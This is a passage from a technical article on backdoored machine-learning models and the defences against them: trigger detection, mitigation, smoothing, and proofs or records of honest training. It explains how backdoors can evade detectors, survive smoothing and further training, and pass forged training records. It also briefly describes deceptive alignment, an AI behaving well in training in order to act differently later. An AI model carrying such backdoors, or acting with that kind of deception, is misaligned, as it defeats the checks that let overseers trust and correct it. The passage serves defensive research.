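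The obfuscation barrier doesn't arise for rules planted through poisoned labels, which a defender can relearn from enough examples of triggers. Kaneko obtained such examples by searching for inputs that activated the backdoor in the model. When the trigger was one or two fixed strings, these examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. When three to eight strings had to appear together, relearning the rule took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings it usually failed.

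Decision trees are more encouraging. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the bank can detect triggers by running the tree once and rejecting any input that ends at an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the bank wants 99 per cent confidence. The bank rejects inputs that end at leaves a random input reaches with probability $10^{-5}$ or less, which are the leaves at depth 17 or more. An honest tree sends at most $1{,}000\times10^{-5}$, or 1 per cent, of random inputs to such leaves, so the trigger usually ends at a shallow leaf of $f$. Since $f^*$ disagrees with $f$ on the trigger, it also disagrees on every input that reaches the same leaves as the trigger in both trees. If the two leaves have depths $k$ and $k^*$, these inputs make up at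 least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs. Their share can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so $k^*$ must be large when $k$ is small.

This method needs no examples, whereas any learning algorithm would need many, but its guarantee requires a smaller $\varepsilon$. For a tree with $s$ leaves, $\varepsilon$ must be less than $(\delta/s)^2$, or $10^{-10}$ in this example, so the guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor that changes one answer in a million.

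Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They hope to find other mechanistic defences, but simple ones can fail. Thomas Read constructed a backdoored logical formula that differs from the original on only one input. Every gate in it receives every possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a detector that looked for unusual patterns at individual gates would miss the trigger.

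### When the attacker chooses the input

Snoogle's customers submit altered applications, which $\mathcal{D}$ might almost never produce. The limit of 0.5 per cent on prediction errors is an average over $\mathcal{D}$, so it doesn't limit errors on these applications. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that voting will catch a signature hidden in an application's last digits, but voting might still catch it, because a model relearned from ordinary applications would probably ignore those digits.

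ARC acknowledges that the random trigger is a stand-in for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. In that case the trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning, and learning a new model from scratch might reproduce the problem. ARC suggests restricting the attacker in other ways, such as limiting its computing budget or requiring it to let the defender see its computation. The second restriction would defeat the obfuscated backdoor, because anyone with the original key can compute the correct answer.

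*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) reverses the roles, so that nature supplies the distribution and the attacker chooses the input. It also changes the defender's task to producing a reliable answer, without recovering the original model's exact output. This setup matches the bank's situation more closely, but it requires assumptions about the correct labels.

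*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) also lets the attacker choose the inputs, but assumes the defender trains its own model honestly. It proves that every efficiently learnable classification task has either an attack that beats all defenders who have roughly the square root of the attacker's computing power, or a defence that withstands all attackers who have roughly the square root of the defender's. Under cryptographic assumptions, it also constructs a task with many valid answers where a defender who computes further after seeing the input can do better than any fixed model. This supports defending when the model is used.

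But the guarantees for classification are weak. With one choice of constants, the defence only has to classify 75 per cent of the attacker's inputs correctly or flag them at a rate that differs from normal by 0.00005. The bank would need a very large batch of inputs to notice that difference.

Access to the weights matters less than the randomness of the trigger. The game gives the bank a full description of the model, but voting uses only the model's answers, so the bank could use voting on a model that stays on Snoogle's servers. Snoogle would have to apply the same function to every query, which the bank can't easily check. The test for decision trees, however, needs the model's internals. Queries are far less useful before deployment, when the bank has no trigger to examine. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves lower bounds on the number of queries needed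 to find a rare trigger.

### Judging the whole model as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, return to the question of whether a model contains a backdoor. Their attacker can only poison the training data, by replacing a fraction $\gamma$ of the clean records, which come from a distribution $P_0$, with records from another distribution $P_b$. An honest algorithm then trains the model. The detector receives a model trained on either clean or poisoned records, with equal probability, and has to guess which. It may also use some additional clean records. A detector has error $\alpha$ if it is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$ for every allowed pair $(P_0, P_b)$.

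They compare this detector with three others that are given progressively more information. The first is given the training data, the second is also given $P_0$ exactly, and the third is given $P_b$ as well. If the attacker's records are sufficiently unlike clean ones, the third detector can do well, since it only has to tell which of two known distributions produced the data. The impossibility result is for the second detector, which has $P_0$ but not $P_b$, so it also applies to the two detectors with less information.

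Let $K$ be the number of possible records, and require the total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_b$ to be at least $1-\beta$. When $K$ is large, a detector with error $\alpha$ needs a training set of at least about

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta K\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

records. With infinitely many possible records, no detector beats a coin toss. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, Pichler and colleagues calculate that the training set would need at least $10^9$ records for a standard table of census data and $10^{942}$ for small images of handwritten digits.

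The square root comes from the birthday problem. In the proof, clean records are uniformly distributed over all $K$ possible records, and the attacker draws poisoned records from a random subset of about $\beta K$ of them. Poisoned data look exactly like clean data as long as no record from the subset repeats. Repeats only become likely after about $\sqrt{\beta K}$ draws.

The hard case is very artificial. A record includes its label, so when records are drawn uniformly, the labels are unrelated to the inputs and a model has nothing to learn. The definition also doesn't require the poisoning to change what the model does. The result therefore rules out a detector that works for every distribution and every attack, but we can infer little from it about photographs or loan applications. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the data or the attacker. They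 also prove that detection is possible when the set of possible records is small. By their bound, with 100 possible records and a tenth of the data poisoned, about 3.8 million training records would be enough for 10 per cent error, provided the detector could see those records and knew $P_0$.

The same argument extends to single inputs. If a suspicious input is as likely to be clean as backdoored and there are infinitely many possible records, even a detector given $P_0$ and the training data can't do better than random guessing. Voting still succeeds in Christiano and colleagues' setting because they draw the trigger from the same distribution as ordinary inputs and limit both functions to a class with a known VC dimension. Pichler and colleagues let the attacker choose the distribution of triggers and place no limit on the functions.

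Narrower detectors can work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that checks for traces of a trigger in the changes that further training makes to a language model's weights. In one set of experiments, it flagged all 50 backdoored models and none of six clean ones. Six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a test that wrongly flags 39 per cent of clean models would still pass all six about 5 per cent of the time.

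Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all papers that propose defences omit false alarm rates on clean models. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, finds that researchers often rely on small datasets and fixed triggers, and fail to test against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Sampling nearby models in practice

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses an idea close to drawing random functions near the suspicious one. The defender has the model's weights and a small set of trusted examples. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each affects the model's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. The model's own answer serves as the new input's label. If the losses rise and fall together, the model probably handles the new input in the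 normal way. Otherwise, the method flags the input.

On image models, the method averaged 0.93 on a combined detection score across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it rated a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one at least 98 per cent of the time. This held even when attackers had trained the model to make its internal activations look normal.

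These are good results against known attacks, but they don't provide the game's guarantee. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must rely on directions in weight space that hardly affect ordinary answers, because otherwise it would reduce accuracy. But a backdoor may use some of the same components as normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied language models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output to another language. Some of the components that responded to the trigger were also the ones the models use to represent natural languages.

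## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't judge Snoogle's model or reliably spot triggers can still clean every model it receives, whether or not the model contains a backdoor. This is like washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The comparison comes from Or Zamir, who helped construct the undetectable backdoors of 2022. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define what such cleaning should achieve and give algorithms, which they call mitigators, that provably achieve it for some kinds of data. The main idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes.

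### Correcting a program with its own answers

Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts modulo $n$, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. It is wrong on 15 per cent of its inputs, scattered at random. To compute $x+y$, draw a random number $u$ and make three calls:

$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\;+,\;P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The two uses of $u$ cancel. With $n = 100$, $x = 37$, $y = 85$ and $u = 50$, the inner calls should give 87 and 35, and the outer call 22, which is $37+85$ modulo 100. If $n$ is large, each call is wrong for about 15 per cent of the choices of $u$. The chance that at least one of the three calls is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances (the union bound), so the result is wrong with probability at most about 45 per cent. If the procedure is repeated 3,000 times with fresh values of $u$, a majority vote over the results fails with probability at most $e^{-15}$,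 or about one in three million.

A malicious programmer would concentrate the errors. If $P$ were wrong on every sum that begins with 37, this would affect at most 1 per cent of inputs when $n = 100$, but the call $P(37,+,u)$ would fail for every $u$. Each query must therefore be uniformly random when taken on its own.

Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Lecture 17*, their notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, describe a method of this kind for polynomials. Let $f$ be a polynomial of degree $d$ in many variables, with arithmetic modulo a large prime. A model $M$ may disagree with $f$ on up to $1/(3(d+1))$ of all inputs, wherever the attacker likes. To find $f(x^*)$, the client draws a random vector $b$ and queries $M$ at

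$$x^*+b,\quad x^*+2b,\quad \ldots,\quad x^*+(d+1)b .$$

Each of these points is uniformly random, so all the answers are right with probability at least $2/3$. Along the line through them, $f$ is a polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable, so the $d+1$ values determine it, including its value at $x^*$.

For example, take $f(x) = 3x+5$ modulo 101 and $x^* = 10$. If $b = 20$, the client queries $M$ at 30 and 50 and gets 95 and 54. Extending the line back to 10 gives $2\cdot95-54 = 136$, or 35 modulo 101, which is the correct value of $f(10)$. The client never asks for $M(10)$, so the result is correct even if Snoogle corrupted that value.

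### What counts as a clean model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require the cleaned model to be independent of Snoogle's choices. The bank can't demand the right answer on every application, because honestly trained models make mistakes too. Many models have an error of at most $\varepsilon_0$, and they consider a backdoor to be any procedure that picks one of these models adversarially. This includes hidden mechanisms with a key, but also backdoors that need no key, such as a secret list of favoured customers or the refusal of everyone from one small postcode.

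The mitigator can query the suspect model $\tilde{M}$ and draw labelled records from the true distribution $\mathcal{D}$. For each $\mathcal{D}$ in some family of distributions, there must be a canonical distribution $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{D}}$ of clean models. Mitigation is secure if, for every $\tilde{M}$ with error at most $\varepsilon_0$, the output $g$ satisfies

$$\lambda(g,\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{D}}) \le \mathrm{negl}(s) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\ell_{\mathcal{D}}(g) \ge \varepsilon_1] \le \mathrm{negl}(s).$$

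Here $s$ is a security parameter and $\lambda$ measures how far the distribution of $g$ is from the canonical distribution $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{D}}$, which depends on the data but not on $\tilde{M}$. If it could depend on $\tilde{M}$, a mitigator that returned Snoogle's model unchanged would pass. A natural choice for $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the output distribution of honest training, which is what the bank would have got by training the model itself.

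The definition of undetectability also compares a model with an honest reference, but there the attacker makes the two similar to avoid being caught, whereas here the client does, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about Snoogle. The bank can check the error of $\tilde{M}$ on held-out records. It usually can't check that $\mathcal{D}$ belongs to the required family, and the guarantee doesn't apply if $\mathcal{D}$ is outside it.

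The strictest choice for $\lambda$ is total variation distance. With this choice, whatever the bank does with the cleaned model, the outcome has almost the same probabilities as it would with a canonical model. For models that predict numbers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also use a weaker, loss-based requirement. For every input, including one the attacker chose, the prediction must lie within $\delta$ of a canonical prediction, except with negligible probability.

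Snoogle may still control the prediction within that band. This matters if the bank approves everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff, because a change smaller than $\delta$ can flip a borderline case. The mitigator can limit this influence by rounding predictions to a coarse grid with a random offset. If the grid spacing is $10\delta$, Snoogle can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 10 percentage points, but predictions may be off by up to $11\delta$.

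A global mitigator returns a complete clean model. A local mitigator receives a single input and returns only the clean answer for that input, which can require much less work. Both must require less work than training a new model. Otherwise the bank could satisfy the definition by discarding Snoogle's model and training its own.

### Labels with a simple structure

The global mitigator by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues handles inputs made of $n$ values, each 1 or −1, with all $2^n$ inputs equally likely. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the input values, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. For example, the majority of three values is

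$$\tfrac12\,(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3).$$

A function is $\tau$-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. The majority function is $\tfrac12$-heavy. The theorem assumes that $\tilde{M}$ and some $\tau$-heavy function $h$ each predict the true labels with a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$.

1. Since $h$ and $\tilde{M}$ are both close to the labels, they are close to each other, and no coefficient differs between them by more than $\tau/3$.
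2. A coefficient that is at least $\tau$ in $h$ is therefore at least $2\tau/3$ in $\tilde{M}$, and one that is zero in $h$ is at most $\tau/3$ in $\tilde{M}$.
3. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool from cryptography, queries $\tilde{M}$ and lists the products with large coefficients. The gap between $\tau/3$ and $2\tau/3$ ensures that the list matches $h$ exactly, whichever accurate model Snoogle supplied.
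4. The mitigator estimates the size of each listed coefficient from fresh labelled records and adds up the terms.

Snoogle's model influences only the list, and the list is the same for every accurate model. The result is therefore secure in total variation distance.

Finding the list is the hard part of learning such functions from scratch. For decision trees with at most $\log_2 n$ questions per input, the known learning method takes on the order of $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ when $n = 1{,}024$, while mitigation takes a number of steps polynomial in $n$. However, these trees are only $2/n$-heavy, so the allowed error rate, $(\tau/6)^2$, is about one in 9 million. The version for yes-or-no answers allows only a quarter of that, or about one in 38 million. A bank would need over a hundred million labelled records just to check that Snoogle's model was accurate enough to clean.

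Linear labels allow local mitigation. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region of $n$-dimensional space, and the correct prediction is close to a linear function of the input. The mitigator picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, queries $\tilde{M}$ at both and extends the straight line through the two answers to $x^*$. If the points are at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x^*$, the estimate is

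$$\frac{r\,\tilde{M}(x') - r'\,\tilde{M}(x)}{r-r'} .$$

It repeats this and takes the median, which ignores a minority of corrupted answers.

Each of the two points must be uniformly distributed over the whole region. Suppose the region is a ball in 100 dimensions centred at $x^*$. If the mitigator picked distances from $x^*$ uniformly, half the points would land within half the radius. That inner ball contains only $2^{-100}$ of the volume, so Snoogle could corrupt every answer there without any measurable loss of accuracy. In $n$ dimensions, the mitigator therefore picks distances with a density proportional to $r^{n-1}$, which matches how volume grows with distance.

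This makes the distances nearly equal, so the division magnifies errors. With $r = 0.99$ and $r' = 0.98$, an error in either answer grows about a hundredfold. For a final error of at most $\delta$, the theorem requires $\tilde{M}$ to be within $\delta/20n$ of the label on at least 99 per cent of inputs. With $n = 100$ input values and $\delta = 0.1$, the error on those inputs can be at most 0.00005. But the mitigator uses no labelled records, and the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes about $n$ records.

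If the noise in the true labels is random and not under Snoogle's control, the magnification falls from about $n$ to about $n^{0.9}$, or from 10,000 to 4,000 when $n = 10{,}000$. The predictions also become correct on average, so Snoogle can't systematically raise a favoured customer's score. Snoogle can bias the basic method only by making the errors of $\tilde{M}$ grow or shrink in proportion to the distance from $x^*$. This shifts the estimates by a constant, which the improved mitigator measures on fresh labelled records and subtracts.

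It then splits the corrected estimates into batches, takes the median of each batch and averages the medians. The more common method averages each batch and then takes the median of those averages, but a single extreme value ruins a batch's average. If a third of the values are corrupt, more than half of all batches of two or more contain a corrupt value.

For polynomials of degree $d$, the mitigator queries $d+1$ points on a line and fits a curve through the answers. It again needs no labelled records, while the number needed to learn from scratch grows like $n^d$ or a similar power. The magnification can reach the order of $(nd^2)^d$, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a mitigator that must recover the true polynomial can't avoid growth of this kind.

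The polynomial $1-\|x\|^2$ equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball in 10,000 dimensions, but it is below 0.01 on all but a fraction $e^{-50}$ of the volume. A model that always answers 0 is therefore almost perfectly accurate whether the true function is this polynomial or zero, so no mitigator that relies on the model's answers can determine whether the correct value at the centre is 1 or 0.

### Why the data must have structure

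A mitigator's one advantage over someone who trains from scratch is that it can query a mostly accurate model at points of its choice. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that this advantage is almost useless for unrestricted distributions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply his result to the case where Snoogle is honest and delivers a model that always gives the correct label.

Suppose a mitigator worked for every distribution. A client without any model could then collect a large enough set of labelled records and treat it as the entire distribution. The client knows every label in the set, so it could answer all the mitigator's queries itself. The mitigator would return a model that is accurate on the set and, by standard learning theory, on new records too. The client would have learned this model from records alone, with little more computation than the mitigator needs.

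The argument fails if the mitigator may assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, because a finite set of records is far from uniform. Under that assumption, queries can help enormously. For example, cryptographers believe it is infeasible to learn from noisy random examples which input bits a parity function depends on, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds them easily with queries.

Knowing that inputs are uniform isn't enough if the labels have no pattern. If the label of every $n$-bit input is an independent coin toss, a mitigator that sees $k$ records and makes $q$ queries can do no better than store the answers in a table and guess the rest. Someone who draws about $2(k+q)$ records can build an equally good table without Snoogle's model. With 20-bit inputs, a table of 100,000 labels gives the right answer only about 55 per cent of the time.

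Both limits apply to mitigators that only query the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether access to the weights would help, but the obfuscated functions of Christiano and colleagues show that it can't always help.

The game by Christiano and colleagues, in which a defender judges single inputs, restricts the attacker in a different place.

| | Detecting triggers | Mitigation |
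|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data distribution | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the suspicious input | Chance | The attacker |
| True labels | Follow a function from a known class exactly | May be noisy, but have a known structure |
| Defender's view of the model | Full description | Queries only |
| Labels available to the defender | Only the suspect model's | Also true labels, in some methods |
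| Aim | Recover the original function's answer | Return a canonical answer |

Both defences rely on random points that the attacker couldn't prepare for. In the detection game, the trigger itself is drawn at random. A mitigator replaces the attacker's input with random inputs and works out the answer it needs from the answers to those. This protects the bank against customers who craft their applications, but only if the correct decisions follow a rule that allows such a replacement. The theorems also assume uniformly distributed inputs, which real loan applications are not, because incomes and ages cluster and many combinations never occur.

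### Adding noise or training further

Randomised smoothing needs much weaker assumptions about the data. The client adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, and let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the input shorter than

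$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.64.

A backdoor with a trigger shorter than $R$ therefore stops working. But the bank has to know a bound on the trigger's size in advance, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that a provider who knows the planned noise can design a larger trigger. More noise widens the protected zone only up to a point, because it also makes the noisy answers less consistent and the model less accurate. A provider could plant a backdoor that withstands any noise the model can tolerate.

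The theorem also guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same answer, and that answer may be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that Snoogle can corrupt the model's answers for every input near one customer's application. The noisy copies then get the same wrong decision, and the bank's accuracy test still doesn't detect the corruption. The researchers' own mitigators avoid this problem by querying points from all over the input space.

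The random Fourier features backdoor shows how completely smoothing can fail. Adding the key $k$ flips the decision on almost every input, so it also flips the decision on almost every noisy copy:

$$\tilde{M}(x+k+e) = -\tilde{M}(x+e)$$

for nearly all noise vectors $e$. If most noisy copies of $x$ lead to a refusal, most noisy copies of $x+k$ lead to an approval, and the vote flips just as the original decision did. Collins and colleagues didn't test smoothing on their implementation, but this argument suggests that it would hardly reduce the key's success rate.

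The client could instead continue training the delivered model on its own clean records, hoping to erase the backdoor with far less work than training from scratch. This uses ordinary gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss and moves all the weights in the direction that reduces it. If no tiny change in any weight affects the loss, the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call a backdoor persistent if it survives such updates, and show that backdoors based on signatures can be persistent.

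A network with zero gradient is easy to build. One way is to run three copies of a network whose units output only 0 or 1, and add a final unit that outputs 1 if the sum of the copies' outputs exceeds 1.5. Changing one weight inside a copy can affect only that copy's output, and the other two still determine the final result. Changing a weight in the final unit slightly, say from 1 to 1.1, doesn't move any possible sum across 1.5. The new network computes exactly what the original did, including its backdoor, and gradient descent never changes it.

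A bank that tried this would probably become suspicious, since the loss wouldn't change at all. It could then refuse the model, or replace the abrupt units with smooth ones and train again. Persistence is a weaker threat than undetectability, because a client who trains the model further has its weights and can inspect them.

White-box undetectable backdoors are harder to assess. In the Fourier version, the key works with any output weights, so further training could disturb the backdoor only by changing the first layer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether these backdoors persist, and Collins and colleagues hadn't tested this by September 2026.

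### When mitigation is easier than detection

Even when nobody has tampered with the model, mitigation can succeed where detection is impossible. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, consider a defender who trains a model $f$ honestly and gives it to an attacker, who returns a difficult input. Detection requires the defender to flag the input whenever $f$ gets it wrong, while mitigation lets the defender compute a new answer, which must be correct unless the defender flags the input. In both cases the defender may flag ordinary inputs only rarely.

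For classification, detection and mitigation can each be turned into the other. A defender who can detect bad inputs can mitigate by returning $f$'s answer together with the flag. To detect bad inputs using a mitigator, the defender compares its answer with $f$'s and flags the input if they differ. Each input has only one right label, so if the mitigator's answer is right and $f$'s is different, $f$ must be wrong.

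This fails when many answers are valid, as when a model writes text. Two good models will usually give different answers, so disagreement doesn't show that either answer is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task where the gap is provable. Each question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question at level $k$ is itself a question at level $k+\sqrt{k}$ or higher. A model trained on $K$ samples can answer questions only up to about level $K$.

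The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions, and after about $\sqrt{K}$ rounds reaches one that the model can't answer. The attacker encrypts the questions in a way that lets the model compute encrypted answers without decrypting anything. The defender can't see a question's difficulty level, and so can't tell which questions are too hard for the model. But to answer such a question, the defender only has to advance by one step of about $\sqrt{K}$ levels, which takes on the order of 1,000 fresh samples for a model trained on a million. Detection remains impossible even with many more samples than the original training used.

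The task is artificial, and the proof needs several strong cryptographic assumptions. Gluch and Goldwasser also say that the equivalence for classification may not hold when the trainer is malicious. A bank with a mitigator could compare the mitigator's answer with that of Snoogle's model and send every disagreement to staff. However, a canonical model is accurate only on average, so it may be the one that is wrong about an application a customer chose. A disagreement would justify a second look at the application, but wouldn't prove that anyone had altered it.

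Attacks have moved towards realistic models faster than provable mitigation. Eggen and colleagues planted their backdoors in modern image networks, whereas the mitigation theorems still require labels close to simple formulas. In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann listed as open questions how well mitigation can work in practice, whether it can be combined with smoothing, and whether natural language has any useful self-correcting structure. A mitigator for language models would have to replace a prompt with prompts that look like random ordinary ones, then use their answers to work out the answer to the original. Rewording the prompt isn't enough, because a provider can corrupt the answers to all its rewordings, just as it can corrupt the decisions on loan applications similar to a given one.

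## Proving that training was done honestly

A bank that can neither judge Snoogle's model nor clean it can ask for evidence of how Snoogle trained it. The algorithm, the records $S$ and the random numbers $r$ together determine a single correct model, but the bank doesn't want to repeat the training to find it. It can instead demand a proof that takes far less work to check than the training took.

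Such a proof could establish any of three things:

- Snoogle ran the agreed code on the agreed records.
- Snoogle trained on the records it lists and on no others.
- The model is nearly as accurate as the best one in an agreed class.

None of these implies all the others. Correct code can run on worthless records, malicious code can process a complete and truthful list of records, and a model can be accurate even if Snoogle ignored both the code and the records.

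### Proving that the agreed code ran

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, defined what a proof of the first statement should achieve. The provider publishes commitments to $S$ and $M$, which are short fingerprints that bind it to the data and the model without revealing them. It then proves that

$$\text{there is an } r \text{ such that } M = \mathrm{Train}(S;r).$$

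The proof is sound if no efficient provider can get a false statement accepted with more than negligible probability. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing about $S$ or $M$ except that the statement is true. The bank owns both, so it mainly needs the proof to be sound and quick to check, but zero knowledge would let a regulator check the proof without seeing customer records.

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of long sums of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a client check such a sum without adding up the terms itself. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 101 and the function $f(x_1,x_2) = 3x_1x_2+2x_1+5$. Snoogle claims that the four values of $f$ with $x_1$ and $x_2$ each set to 0 or 1 add up to 27.

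1. Snoogle sends $g_1(x) = 7x+10$, which should equal $f(x,0)+f(x,1)$. The bank checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1) = 10+17 = 27$.
2. The bank picks a random number, say 4, and computes $g_1(4) = 38$. Snoogle sends $g_2(x) = 12x+13$, which should equal $f(4,x)$. The bank checks that $g_2(0)+g_2(1) = 13+25 = 38$.
3. The bank picks another random number, say 9, and computes $f(4,9)$ itself. The result is 121, or 20 modulo 101, which matches $g_2(9)$.

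If Snoogle had claimed a total of 30, it would have had to send a different line as $g_1$. Two different lines share at most one point, so unless the bank happened to pick that point, Snoogle would have had to lie again in the next round, and the bank would have caught it at the end. A sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds. Real systems replace 101 with a number of up to about 256 bits, which makes it practically impossible to get away with a lie by luck.

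*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this protocol to prove individual steps of fine-tuning in which a provider adapts an existing language model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. The verifier checks the model's predictions, the gradient calculations and the updates to the added matrices. For functions that aren't sums of products, the provider proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

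*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also combine the proofs of many training steps into one, so the client's work hardly grows with the length of the run.

| | What the provider trains | Proving time per step | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | All weights of an image network with 10 million | 22 minutes | 0.1 seconds for the whole run |
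| Liao and colleagues | Small additions to models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 for commitments | Under 4 seconds per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Small additions to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds | 0.2 seconds for the whole run |

At these speeds, proving a 10,000-step run would take about two days with the fastest fine-tuning system and 153 days for the image network. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. The proof must cover every intermediate value, and it often uses 256-bit numbers where the original computation uses 8 or 16 bits.

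Faster ways to check execution require more trust. A processor with a protected area can sign a statement about the code it ran, but the client must then trust the chip's manufacturer. Several providers can also run the same training and have a referee settle any disagreement, which works if at least one provider is honest.

### When the arithmetic isn't exact

All of these proofs use exact arithmetic, but graphics processors round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, because each sum is rounded back to 16,777,216, but adding 2 at once gives 16,777,218. The order of additions can therefore change the total. A processor that adds many numbers in parallel may use a different order each time, so two honest runs with the same $r$ can end with different weights.

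Existing systems avoid the problem by proving a version of the training that uses whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that this isn't the computation the processors performed. They propose making the processors add in a fixed order and proving the actual rounded arithmetic. Fixing the order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent.

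In their design, the provider commits to intermediate results throughout the run, and an auditor later demands proofs for a random sample of them. The auditor also records traffic between the machines, because the provider could otherwise invent consistent results for computations that never took place. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the cost of the proofs. However, they haven't built the system and list thirteen open problems.

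The verifier could instead accept small discrepancies. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that relaxing each check in a standard protocol a little isn't enough, because a dishonest prover can use the full allowance in every round to gradually shrink a large error until it passes. They prevent this by setting the tolerances backwards from the last check, so that a large error in the result almost certainly stays too large at every later check.

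The number of extra digits their proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation, which is the length of the longest chain of operations where each depends on the one before. Training is very deep because every step starts from the result of the last one.

Any tolerance also lets a malicious provider alter the weights slightly. Snoogle could hide customer data in their low-order digits and still pass the check.

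### Checking a record of the training run

Keeping a record of training and repeating parts of it costs much less than a cryptographic proof. Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and co-authors introduced in 2021, works this way. The provider saves the model at checkpoints $M_1, \ldots, M_n$, together with the training algorithm and the records $D_i$ used between one checkpoint and the next. If $\Delta(M_i, D_i)$ is the change that the algorithm should make, the verifier repeats some of the intervals and checks that

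$$\|M_{i+1} - M_i - \Delta(M_i, D_i)\| \le B ,$$

where $B$ allows for differences between processors.

Proofs of training were originally meant to settle who owns a model, assuming that a thief would have the final weights but no record of the training. But thieves can forge a record. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) divide successful forgeries into those that manipulate the training algorithm so that it leads to the stolen model and those that fabricate data to do so. Earlier researchers had already forged records that passed the retraining check. Chang and colleagues also defeated a check that looks only at statistics of the checkpoints.

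Their own defence constructs artificial data that, if trained on, would lead from one checkpoint to the next. It then trains new models on that data and measures their accuracy. If several parties claim a model, the one whose record gives the most accurate new models wins. This doesn't help the bank much, because it has only one provider and nobody disputes that Snoogle trained the model. If Snoogle had trained on poisoned data, its checkpoints would still be genuine, and it would only have to lie about the data.

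Proofs of training data address this. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a check that relies on a model doing unusually well, for a while, on records it was just trained on. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that the check can confirm that Snoogle used the listed records, but not that it used no others.

Their own method records every step of the training run, including a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step and a hash of the data. The verifier checks that each step starts with the weights the previous one produced, and the system repeats a random 1 per cent of the steps.

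To keep the fingerprints cheap, Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed matrix $Q$ with only a few columns and hash the result. An edit $E$ to the weights leaves this fingerprint unchanged only if

$$EQ = 0 .$$

If $Q$ is random and has $l$ columns, this is practically impossible unless $E$ changes more than $l$ entries in every row it alters. Snoogle therefore can't secretly change only a few weights between steps. An attack designed to avoid the fingerprint still left detectable traces in a model with 100 million parameters.

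Repeating 1 per cent of the steps catches at least one of $k$ false steps with probability

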